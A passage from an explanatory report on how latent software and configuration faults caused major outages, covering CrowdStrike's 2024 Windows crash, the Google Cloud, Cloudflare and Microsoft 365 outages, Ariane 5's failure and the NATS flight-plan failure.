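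Cloudflare restored the processor protection within days and began adding performance measurements to the rule tests. It changed its procedure so that routine rules would go out in stages, but it could still release a rule worldwide immediately during an active attack. It also replaced PCRE that month with an engine inspired by RE2, Google's linear-time library. A year later Cloudflare reported that the switch had made no measurable difference to overall processor use and had reduced the slowest matches. The switch caused one new problem, because the first version of the new engine's cache used a "staggering" amount of memory until engineers reworked it. The safer engine seems to have had few drawbacks, which suggests that Cloudflare had kept the old one more out of habit than as a considered trade-off. In March 2021 Cloudflare began replacing the old firewall with one written in Rust, which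 it offered first to 10% of new accounts (Cloudflare, 2021).

The new procedure covered firewall rules but not everything else that Cloudflare sent out as quickly. According to Cloudflare (2025), an outage in December 2025 began with a change sent through a similar fast channel. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) then acknowledged that the company still did not release configuration changes in stages, the way it released software. Staff had again lost time because security controls kept them out of the tools they needed. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had moved most internal configuration changes to gradual release and created backup ways into 18 key services. In April, more than 200 staff practised using the emergency access.

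## Why did a CrowdStrike update crash Windows computers when earlier updates had worked?

The security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to all its customers at once, as Cloudflare had done with firewall rules. One update, on 19 July 2024, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Each rule could set conditions in 21 fields, but CrowdStrike's software supplied values for only 20. Four earlier updates had worked because none of them set a real condition in the 21st field. The 19 July update did, which made the software read past the end of its list of values and crash Windows.

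CrowdStrike published the fullest account, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, on 6 August 2024. Microsoft analysed the crash separately and largely confirmed CrowdStrike's findings, according to BornCity's *Microsoft's analysis of the CrowdStrike incident and recommendations*.

### Rules sent as data

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can monitor every program that starts and every file that changes, and block the ones it identifies as malicious. It also loads early in start-up, before most malware can run.

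Attackers change their methods faster than CrowdStrike can release new sensors, so the company delivers the rules separately from the code, which comes with each sensor release. The rules come in numbered data files called channel files, which CrowdStrike updates several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024).

A template type, which is part of the sensor's code, is like a blank form that lists the fields a rule about one kind of activity can use. A template instance is a completed form, in which a CrowdStrike engineer has entered a regular expression as the criterion for each field. The channel file carries the instances to the customer's computer, where the sensor's content interpreter compares their criteria with activity on the machine.

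Sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024, introduced a template type for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike distributed the rules for this type in Channel File 291. A definitions file declared 21 inputs for the template type, but the sensor code that collected the data for each event supplied only 20. CrowdStrike did not check that the two numbers matched when it built the sensor.

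### A small version of the mismatch

Suppose that the definitions file declares three fields (the name of the pipe, the program that opened it and the user's account) and that the sensor supplies only the first two. When a program called `app.exe` opens a pipe called `chat`, the sensor prepares a list of two memory addresses, where the interpreter can find the text `chat` and `app.exe`. The memory just after the list holds unrelated data.

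| Field | What the sensor supplies | Criterion in the old rule | Criterion in the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe name | Address of `chat` | `chat` | `chat` |
| Program | Address of `app.exe` | `app.exe` | `app.exe` |
| Account | Nothing | Anything (a wildcard) | `admin` |

Under the old rule, the first two fields match. The third criterion is a wildcard, which any text satisfies, so the interpreter doesn't look up the account and correctly reports a match even though the value is missing.

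The new rule differs only in its last field. To check whether the account is `admin`, the interpreter looks in the third position of the list, which is past the end. It treats the unrelated data there as a memory address and tries to read text from it. The read fails unless that address happens to be valid.

A memory dump that CrowdStrike published from one of the crashed computers shows the same sequence with 20 addresses instead of two. The 21st value did not point to valid memory. Its position suggests it was the start of the sensor's own record for the first input, so the interpreter appears to have treated the length of a piece of text as part of an address. The interpreter did not check whether the list had a 21st entry. It did check for zero, the usual sign of a missing value, but leftover data is rarely zero.

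### Why the tests and earlier updates missed it

CrowdStrike tested the new template type both manually and automatically. The automated tests ran 12 cases, chosen to represent normal operation, on every supported version of Windows. They checked that the right data reached the interpreter and that the right alerts came out. But every instance in the test channel file had a wildcard in the 21st field. The 12 cases may have varied in other ways, but none tested a non-wildcard value in that field.

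Microsoft's driver certification programme also tested the sensor extensively. Those tests used the channel files current at the time, and none of these had a real criterion in the 21st field either.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the dates of what followed:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | Sensor 7.11 becomes available to all customers |
| 5 March | The template type passes a stress test, and the first live rule goes out |
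| 8 to 24 April | Three more rules go out and work as intended |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | Two more rules go out, one with a real criterion in the 21st field |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty content |

The stress test was probably the most demanding of these checks, but it could not have found the fault. To maximize the load on the system, CrowdStrike used a template instance that matched any value in every field, so the interpreter never had to examine the 21st value. The test measured whether the sensor could handle a large number of matches, and the sensor passed.

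CrowdStrike also ran each new instance through a content validator, a program that checks channel files before release. The validator passed the July rules because they matched the definitions file, which allowed 21 fields. The form in which engineers write their rules was generated from the same file, so it showed 21 fields and engineers had good reason to fill in the last one. Because the validator compared rules only with the definitions file, it could not detect that the sensor departed from that file.

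The July review attributed the release to "a bug in the Content Validator". The August analysis also lists a logic error in the validator, but its details suggest the validator was less to blame. The mistake was in the sensor code, which CrowdStrike later corrected to supply 21 values. A better validator would have compared the rule with what the sensor actually supplied, or run the rule on a sensor.

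CrowdStrike explains that it released the July rules because the template type had passed its tests in March, because it trusted the validator, and because the earlier rules had worked. None of this evidence involved reading the 21st value, so more updates of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. The fault stayed dormant for 142 days after the sensor's general release, compared with the seven years between Knight's broken count and its outage.

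New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to channel files, so a customer with an older sensor would still have received the July rules at the same time as everyone else, and would have been exposed if that sensor was version 7.11 or later.

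On 19 July, the data in a CrowdStrike channel file led the sensor's kernel driver to perform a read that no earlier rule had required. Channel files are "configuration data" and not code or kernel drivers, as CrowdStrike stresses, but they determined which of the sensor's instructions ran. Their status as data may explain why the company released them with fewer precautions.

### Why the whole machine stopped, and repair was manual

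An ordinary program has its own area of memory. If it reads an address that doesn't exist, Windows can close that program and leave the others running. Kernel drivers share memory with the operating system. After a serious error there, other data in that memory may also be damaged, so Windows halts the whole computer and shows a blue error screen.

CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from bad content. Programmers usually do this by wrapping a risky operation in a handler, such as try-except, which takes over if the operation fails. But Windows does not allow a driver to handle this particular error. The debugger's description of the crash includes the sentence "This cannot be protected by try-except".

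Withdrawing the content after 78 minutes protected computers that had been switched off or disconnected, but it did little for those that had already crashed, because the sensor had saved the faulty file to disk. When a computer restarted, the driver loaded early, read the file and crashed again, often before the machine could download a corrected version. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes millions of machines caught in such reboot loops. Microsoft's crash data fits this description, with an average of about two crashes per affected machine. Among the computers that share crash reports with the company, this driver caused no crashes on 18 July and more than 4 million on 19 July, on over 2 million machines, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*.

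At Cloudflare, one engineer with access to the right control could restore the whole network, but CrowdStrike's customers often had to send somebody to each computer to start it in a recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, Windows' built-in encryption, that person might also need a long recovery key, which some organisations had trouble finding. Microsoft issued instructions, scripts and a recovery tool. More than 5,000 of its support engineers worked on the problem around the clock, according to Microsoft (2024). Many computers were running again within hours. By 29 July about 99% of Windows sensors were back online, which is close to normal because the number usually varies by about 1% from week to week.

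Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The outage still disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines, because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that run critical services.

Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights and put its loss at about $500 million, according to Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026). CrowdStrike's shares fell by 32% in the 11 days after the outage, which took $25 billion off its market value. That drop mainly reflects what investors expected to happen to CrowdStrike's business, so it is a poor guide to the damage its customers suffered. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in CrowdStrike's annual accounts and the company's next quarterly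 filing together show about $196 million of direct expenses from the incident up to the end of April 2026, after expected insurance payments.

### Six findings and their fixes

CrowdStrike's analysis lists six findings, each with at least one fix:

| Finding | Fix |
|---|---|
| Nothing checked the number of fields when CrowdStrike built the sensor | The build tools check it from 27 July 2024 |
| The interpreter did not check whether the requested value was in the list | CrowdStrike added this check on 25 July, and corrected the sensor code to supply 21 values |
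| The tests of template types covered too few kinds of criteria | Automated tests now try a real criterion in every field of every template type |
| The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values | The validator was to reject criteria for values the sensor does not supply, from 19 August |
| CrowdStrike did not run each new rule in the interpreter before release | Every new rule now goes through tests of this kind |
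| New rules went to all customers at once | Rules go out in stages, and customers can choose when and where to accept them |

The most valuable fix to the sensor is the check inside the interpreter, which, like Cloudflare's processor protection, works even against mistakes nobody has spotted. If another template type supplied too few values, the affected rule might fail to detect an attack, but the computer would keep running. The new check in the build tools is narrower, but CrowdStrike used it to examine all its other template types, on every operating system, and found none with the wrong number of inputs. So the mismatch seems to have been an isolated mistake, although the missing check in the interpreter had left the sensor exposed to any mistake of that kind.

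Customers' computers would still have the faulty sensor code until they installed a corrected version, due by 9 August. As a stopgap, CrowdStrike also changed the validator to accept only wildcards in the 21st field. In effect, this made the faulty path dormant again, but CrowdStrike now knew about it and enforced the condition that kept it harmless.

CrowdStrike said the scenario was "now incapable of recurring". This is probably true for Channel File 291, because many separate safeguards now prevent it. It is less clear how well the fixes protect against a different fault in the interpreter. CrowdStrike had begun to extend fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed data, to other kinds of rule, and had hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

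### Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024 for gross negligence, breach of contract and computer trespass, among other claims. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta accuses CrowdStrike of releasing the update with hardly any testing and no staged rollout, and of installing it on Delta's computers without the airline's consent. CrowdStrike replied that Georgia law and its contract with Delta limit the damages. In August 2024 its lawyer had put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

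In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The ruling, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, cites Delta's argument that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error. CrowdStrike's own analysis supports that argument. The sensor evaluated the new rules the next time Windows notified it of named-pipe activity. Programs use named pipes constantly, so a test machine with the current sensor would very probably have crashed soon after it received the file.

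Delta was by far the hardest hit of the US airlines, with disruption lasting five days. CrowdStrike and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in blaming Delta, attribute its slow recovery to outdated systems and its refusal of offers of help. Still, the update alone cannot explain why Delta took so much longer to recover than other airlines that received the same file.

The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026. A federal court dismissed a shareholder suit against the company in January 2026, and in May an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by airline passengers.

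### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss how to prevent a repeat. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes talks on safer ways to release updates and on sharing information about how the products work. A longer-term aim was to let security products do more of their work outside the kernel, where a crash would normally stop only the product. Selected companies were due to receive an early version of a platform for this in July 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*.

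Microsoft made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that a security product can now run as an ordinary program, be notified of events such as a new process or a change to a file, and ask Windows to block them. Windows also has recovery mechanisms intended to get the computer running again if a product or one of its rules causes trouble at start-up. These would address the reboot loops of 2024 if they work when needed, which is uncertain because they too will rarely run.

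CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. Its technology chief described the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, which suggests that the company will keep its own kernel driver for now.

The new platform also has a kernel driver, written by Microsoft. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher's study of the driver, found that it contains no detection rules of its own. Security products upload rules to it, and it applies them to events in the kernel, including activity on named pipes. This is close to the arrangement that failed at CrowdStrike, where kernel code also acted on rules that arrived as data. Microsoft's driver has the advantage of being written in Rust, which normally checks that a requested item is in a list before reading it. Because the driver is shared, Microsoft can also test it more thoroughly than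 each company could test its own. But if a rule reached a faulty path in the driver, the fault would be present on every computer that uses the platform, whichever company's security product it runs.

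## Why did the faults at Google Cloud, Cloudflare DNS and Microsoft 365 show no symptom when released?

The faults at Google Cloud, Cloudflare and Microsoft caused no trouble at first because releasing them did not create the conditions in which they failed. At Google, no policy used the new code yet. At Cloudflare, the new setting belonged to a service that was not live. At Microsoft, the servers had not yet run under a particular combination of heavy load and reduced capacity. In each case, something else triggered the fault at a later date. CrowdStrike's outage followed the same pattern, with the faulty sensor code shipping almost five months before the rule that made it crash.

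| | Google Cloud | Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the fault | 29 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | July 2026 |
| Outage | 12 June 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 12 November 2026 |
| Gap | 14 days | 38 days | More than three months |
| Trigger | A policy with blank fields | A new test location | Maintenance, rerouted traffic and peak load together |
| Time to recover | Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region | 62 minutes | 23 hours 50 minutes |

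### Google Cloud: a check with nothing to check

Customers' programs use Google Cloud by sending requests to its APIs. Before Google acts on a request, a program called Service Control checks it against the customer's policies, including the quota, which limits how much of a service the customer can use. Each region has its own copy of Service Control and its own policy tables, which Google keeps in its Spanner database.

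On 29 May 2025 Google added another quota check to Service Control and released it one region at a time. According to Google's incident report, reprinted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) on the status page of its customer Ventrata, the new code ran only if a policy required it, and no policy did during the rollout. Google could therefore complete the release in every region without running the faulty code.

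On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy that required it entered the Spanner tables with some fields mistakenly left blank. Google copies quota policies between regions almost instantly, so within seconds Service Control was reading the blank fields in every region. It crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Customers of Google Cloud, Google Workspace and Google's security products received "503" (service unavailable) errors.

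The Google crash came from a null pointer. A pointer is a stored memory address where a program can find a value. If there is no value, the pointer is usually null, a reserved address that means "nothing here". Suppose a policy limits a shop's website to 1,000 requests a minute. The program follows the pointer to the number 1,000 and compares it with the shop's request count. If somebody leaves the limit blank, the pointer is null. A program that follows it anyway tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, and the operating system stops the program. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks, also describes the crash as code trying to use data that didn't exist.

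Programmers normally guard against this by checking for null first. CrowdStrike's sensor had such a check, but it didn't help because the bad value was leftover data, not null. At Google, a null check would have caught the value that caused the crash.

Google also regrets that the new check had no flag. A flag would have let engineers turn the check on gradually, starting with Google's own internal projects, and Google writes that it would then have caught the problem in staging, before customers saw it. But if engineers had turned the flag on everywhere in early June, when no policy used the check, each region would have looked as healthy as it did during the release. The flag would have helped only if it was still off in most regions when the first such policy arrived. Google's stated remedy, flags that are off by default for all changes to critical programs, makes this more likely but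 doesn't guarantee it.

The new check came with a "red button", a kill switch for that one path. The bad policy reached every region within seconds. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, found the cause within ten, had the button ready after about 25, and finished applying it worldwide within 40. They found the cause sooner than Cloudflare's engineers had in 2019 but took longer to switch off the faulty part.

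Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a larger region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the Spanner table they all had to read. Engineers usually prevent such a surge with randomised exponential backoff. A program that fails to get an answer waits a random time, up to a set limit, before it tries again, and doubles the limit after each failure.

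Suppose 1,000 copies restart at once, and the database can answer 100 of them a second but almost none when swamped. If every copy retries once a second, the database receives about 1,000 requests a second and stays swamped. With backoff, each copy retries at a random moment within a window that doubles each time, from one second for the first retry to 16 seconds for the fifth. By then only about 63 requests arrive each second, and the database can answer them all. The randomness matters as much as the doubling, because copies that doubled their waits in step would all retry at the same moments.

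Service Control had no such backoff. This second weakness had probably done no harm when only a few copies restarted at a time, so nobody had reason to notice it before 12 June. Google's engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases.

The software platform GitLab, a large Google Cloud customer, was disrupted for 2 hours 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Google's public status page ran on infrastructure that had also failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

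Google's early explanations were accurate but covered only the trigger. During the outage, one of its community managers, matthewnichols (2025), blamed an incorrect change to its API endpoints. In its first analysis, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google blamed an invalid automated quota update. If Google had only corrected the policy, the code of 29 May would have stayed in every region and crashed again at the next blank field.

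Google also promised to copy global data in stages, even where the business wants it everywhere at once, and to make Service Control "fail open", so that a request goes through if a check breaks. Failing open is an easy choice for quotas, because at worst some customers temporarily use more than their share, but it would be a poor choice for authorisation checks, which the same layer of Google's systems also performs.

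### Cloudflare: a setting for a service that did not exist yet

Cloudflare's outage a month later involved no new code. It took down 1.1.1.1, a free public resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. Browsers cannot find most websites without a working resolver, so to many of its users the whole internet appeared to be down.

Cloudflare runs the resolver in data centres around the world, and all of them announce the same addresses to neighbouring networks, so traffic can go to any of them. Each service has a "topology", a list of the locations that should announce its addresses. For most services the list covers every location. Some customers have to keep their data within certain countries, so the services Cloudflare sells them have shorter lists.

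On 6 June 2025 Cloudflare prepared a topology for a future service of this restricted kind and accidentally included the resolver's addresses. Cloudflare (2025) published the sequence of events the day after the outage:

| Time | The new service's topology | Where the network announced 1.1.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June, 17:38 UTC | Includes the resolver's addresses by mistake, but is not in use | Every location, as before |
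| 14 July, 21:48 UTC | Engineers add one offline location for internal testing | The network starts withdrawing the addresses worldwide |
| 14 July, 22:20 UTC | Engineers restore the previous configuration | Most locations again |
| 14 July, 22:54 UTC | Unchanged | Every location |

Adding the test location made the network refresh its routes everywhere. The refreshed settings assigned the resolver to a single location, which was offline.

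Cloudflare's alerts depend on measurements of the running service, such as the number of queries that reach the resolver. In the 38 days before 14 July, the mistake did not change traffic, routes or error rates, so none of these alerts could have fired, however sensitive they were. Somebody would have had to examine the settings themselves to find the mistake, for instance by calculating which routes the network would announce if it reloaded them that day and comparing the result with the routes in use.

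The alerts worked once the addresses began to disappear. Traffic started to fall at 21:52, and the first alerts came at 22:01.

Several engineers had reviewed the release, and it presumably looked safe because it added an offline location to a service with no users. Cloudflare did not release the change in stages. The company was moving from an old addressing system, which used fixed lists of data centres for each block of addresses, to a newer one that could release changes gradually. During the move it had to keep the two systems synchronised, and updates to the old one still went everywhere at once.

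A staged rollout on 6 June would not have revealed the problem, because the setting had no effect in any location. A staged rollout on 14 July would very probably have caught it. The first data centre to apply the change would have stopped announcing 1.1.1.1 and its resolver traffic would have collapsed, while other data centres answered users' queries. Google staged the release of its code but then applied the policy everywhere at once, so it also lacked a staged rollout when one would have worked.

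Restoring the addresses took longer than withdrawing them. Returning to the old configuration brought traffic back to about 77% of normal almost at once. But about 23% of the servers had already been automatically reconfigured to stop using the addresses, and Cloudflare normally takes hours to reverse such changes to avoid causing a second outage. Its engineers checked the change in test locations and then sped up the rollout. People who reached the resolver through the name cloudflare-dns.com were mostly unaffected because that name leads to different addresses.

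At 21:54, two minutes after traffic began to fall, the Indian network Tata Communications started announcing one block of the resolver's addresses as its own. Cloudflare concluded that its own withdrawal of the addresses had only made Tata's announcement visible. The timing could have misled investigators, because the announcement looked just like a hijack, in which one network takes over another's traffic.

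### Microsoft 365: three ordinary conditions at once

Engineers at Google and Cloudflare could point to a change made on the day of the outage, but there was no such change at Microsoft.

On 12 November 2026 many customers lost access to Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook's email and calendars. Teams, Copilot, SharePoint and other services that depend on it also had problems. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next, though its severity varied by region and time. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, calls it one of the biggest outages in Microsoft 365's history and estimates that it affected his own email for nearly 18 hours. WinFuture's *Microsoft-Ausfall* (2026) reports that some messages never arrived and that security functions also failed.

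Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026; final version, 20 November) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry Exchange Online's traffic. The defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used and was absent from standard Windows, so Microsoft could not rely on other Windows users to encounter it first.

The Microsoft 365 bug arrived in July, in an update meant to fix an earlier problem. Microsoft's preliminary report of 15 November, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), describes a staged rollout that took several weeks and showed no issues. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing disruption.

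Programs often protect shared data with a lock that only one task can hold at a time. The defect caused lock contention, meaning that many tasks had to wait for the same lock.

Microsoft has published no figures for the lock, but an invented example shows how its tests could miss the fault. Suppose each request needs 10 milliseconds of ordinary work, which any processor core can do, and 1 millisecond holding the lock. The lock can then serve at most 1,000 requests a second, however many cores the server has. A four-core server runs out of processor time first, at about 364 requests a second. The lock is then free almost two-thirds of the time, so a test can push the server to its limit without a serious queue forming for the lock.

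With 32 cores, the server can process about 2,900 requests a second, so the lock becomes the limit. If 1,100 requests arrive each second, the queue grows by 100 a second, and after ten minutes 60,000 requests are waiting in memory. Tasks that keep checking whether the lock is free can also use up processor time. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the real defect exhausted both processors and memory.

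Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on older machines with fewer cores. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know whether an update would cause problems in the weakest part of its network. This works for most performance problems, since an update that needs more processing power hurts the weakest machine first, but this defect affected more powerful machines first. The simulated traffic in the labs also differed from the traffic the servers received in November. The staged rollout used real traffic, but evidently not under the conditions that exposed the defect.

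Microsoft's final report lists three such conditions: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. The next table uses invented figures to show how a system can survive any two of these conditions but not all three. It assumes ten servers, normal traffic of 1,000 requests a second, and a defect that makes a server stop responding when it receives more than 120 requests a second.

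| Conditions | Requests a second | Working servers | Load on each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Maintenance and Teams traffic | 1,050 | 9 | 117 |
| Maintenance and peak load | 1,050 | 9 | 117 |
| Teams traffic and peak load | 1,100 | 10 | 110 |
| All three | 1,100 | 9 | 122 |
| After one server stops responding | 1,100 | 8 | 138 |
| After a second stops | 1,100 | 7 | 157 |

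The last two rows show how the failure spread. When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management automatically sent its users to the servers that still worked. This is the right response to one broken machine, but here it pushed the remaining servers closer to the load that triggered the defect, and each further failure added to that load. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If traffic stayed the same, the remaining fifth would have faced about five times their usual load.

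The figure of 120 requests a second was only an approximate limit. Teams traffic had moved about 15 hours before the main outage, and isolated servers in some regions began to fail during that time. These failures were an early sign of the defect, but Microsoft did not recognise a wider problem until the American working day was under way.

Microsoft had divided its infrastructure into separate "capacity units" to keep a failure in one region from reaching others. The units did not contain the failure because of another issue, which the preliminary report did not explain. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, counts the failed containment as a cause of the outage alongside the bug and the reduced capacity.

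The phrase "perfect storm" in Endicott's headline fits Microsoft's preliminary account better than its final one. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for these products, at first blamed "three main factors", one of which was the defect. In the preliminary report, Microsoft also attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the gateway's servers, to an unrelated issue the day before. In the final report, it attributes the loss to planned maintenance and accepts that all three conditions together were within normal operating parameters. Companies schedule maintenance, American traffic peaks every working day, and Teams is designed to switch gateways when it has trouble with one. As long as the defect remained, a similar combination was likely to occur eventually.

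At about 19:20 UTC, three hours after the first high-priority alert, the engineers established that the heavy load came from missing servers rather than extra users. They restarted servers, but waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they came back, much as the restarting copies of Service Control had overwhelmed Google's database. Rolling back recent updates had no effect because the faulty one was months old. Lamanna explained that Microsoft's usual rollback tools and feature flags could not quickly undo such an old change. The engineers instead wrote a new update that returned the Windows code to its earlier behaviour, and began to release it about 15 hours after they recognised the problem.

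Recovery times probably differed partly because Cloudflare could undo the change that had triggered its outage and Google had prepared a switch to turn off the faulty code. A set of operating conditions triggered Microsoft's outage, so its engineers had to find the defect before they could remove it.

### What a quiet release proves

A release without problems is evidence that the change works under the conditions it has met so far, and for some faults that is enough. Cloudflare's slow firewall rule of 2019 raised an alarm within three minutes because it ran on almost every request. An hour of normal traffic without an alarm would have been good evidence that such a rule was safe.

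Google's rollout did not test the new quota check, because the check never ran. Cloudflare's topology was also untested, since it was in the live network for 38 days but did not decide any routes. Waiting longer could not have exposed either fault unless somebody also supplied the missing policy at Google or the missing location at Cloudflare, though it would eventually expose a fault that appears once in a million requests.

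Microsoft had stronger evidence that its update was safe. The updated code was running on gateways worldwide and had handled dozens of American working-day peaks. This was good evidence that it could handle a normal peak at normal capacity, but weak evidence that it could handle a peak that coincided with maintenance and a shift of Teams traffic.

If peak load occurs 20% of the time, maintenance of this size 5%, and a shift of Teams traffic 1%, and the three are independent, they coincide 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. These percentages are guesses, but with similar values, three months without an outage would be unsurprising even if the defect caused one every time the conditions coincided. Microsoft could have learned more by deliberately creating all three conditions for an hour on a small group of its newer servers.

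## Why did the backup fail together with the main system in Ariane 5 and UK air traffic control?

The backup systems on the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and at NATS, the UK's air traffic service, in 2023 failed because each ran the same software as the main system and received the same or nearly the same data, so it hit the same error. In both designs, a unit also shut down after an error it could not handle. That rule is sensible if the other unit is healthy, but here it shut down both. Neither backup failed from extra load, unlike Microsoft's gateway servers, which failed one after another because each failure pushed more traffic onto the rest.

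### Ariane 5 and a function left over from Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to software that no longer had a purpose by that point in the flight.

Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference systems, which sensed rotation and acceleration to work out which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The main computer steered the engine nozzles using data from the active system, while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

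Engineers had taken the design of these units, and nearly all their software, from Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the unit before launch by finding which way was down and which way was north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. Ariane 4 kept it running so that if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, controllers could restart it without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The designers let the function run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode because the ground equipment needed that long to take back control. The feature proved useful once, in 1989.

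Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. Its engineers kept it, Lions presumes, because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The alignment code was inherited, like Knight's retired trading code, but it ran on every flight. Only its behavior when one number became too large was dormant.

### A number that did not fit

That number, called the horizontal bias, indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold fractions and very large values. It then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, a whole number stored in 16 binary digits.

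Sixteen binary digits allow 2^16, or 65,536, different patterns. Half of them stand for negative numbers, so the range is −32,768 to 32,767, and a bias of 40,000 is too large to represent. On Ariane 5, a bias outside this range caused an exception, an error that interrupts the normal run of a program, and the programmers had included no instructions for handling it at this point in the code.

The engineers had analyzed the code and found seven variables that could cause such an error, and they protected four of them. Protecting a variable takes processor time, and the project aimed to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range.

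This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the value low for as long as the alignment function ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. To use an invented figure, a bias that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5 if it rose in proportion to velocity. Lions found no sign that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code did not record why three variables had no protection, so an outside reviewer would have struggled to spot the assumption.

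Capping the value at 32,767 would have been a simple protection. The stored bias would then have been wrong, but this would not have mattered because it served no purpose in flight.

### Why the units shut themselves down

The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving a record of it and stopping its processor. Lions blames a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for those failures. If vibration damages a chip in one unit, that unit's readings may be wrong, but the same chip in the other unit is probably fine, so the damaged unit should stop quickly to let the main computer switch to the other one. Stopping is final because a unit that restarts in flight cannot easily work out the rocket's orientation again.

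The backup unit failed first, 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. The active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. Neither unit had a hardware fault. The active unit then sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data, so the computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the airflow tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

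One realistic test on the ground would very probably have exposed the fault, because the trigger was Ariane 5's ordinary trajectory. Engineers could have put a unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the new flight path, but nobody did. In simulations of the whole flight, they replaced the units with simpler software models. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered them already qualified and partly because the test signals would not have been precise enough. Lions accepts these arguments as technically valid but would have preferred a less precise test with the real units. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), the simulations did not take the alignment function into account. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the trajectory of the lost flight,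 it failed in the same way.

### A flight that left the UK in North Dakota

The trigger at NATS was far rarer. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, its flight planning system received a valid plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The main source outside NATS is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator.

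Airlines describe a route as a series of waypoints (named positions on the map) and airways (fixed routes between them). Eurocontrol, the body that distributes flight plans in Europe, adds a more detailed list of waypoints to each plan and keeps the airline's original text. The NATS software extracts the UK part for the air traffic controllers. It uses the detailed list to find where the flight enters and leaves UK airspace, then looks for the same names in the original text. If the exit point isn't there, it tries the next waypoint in the detailed list.

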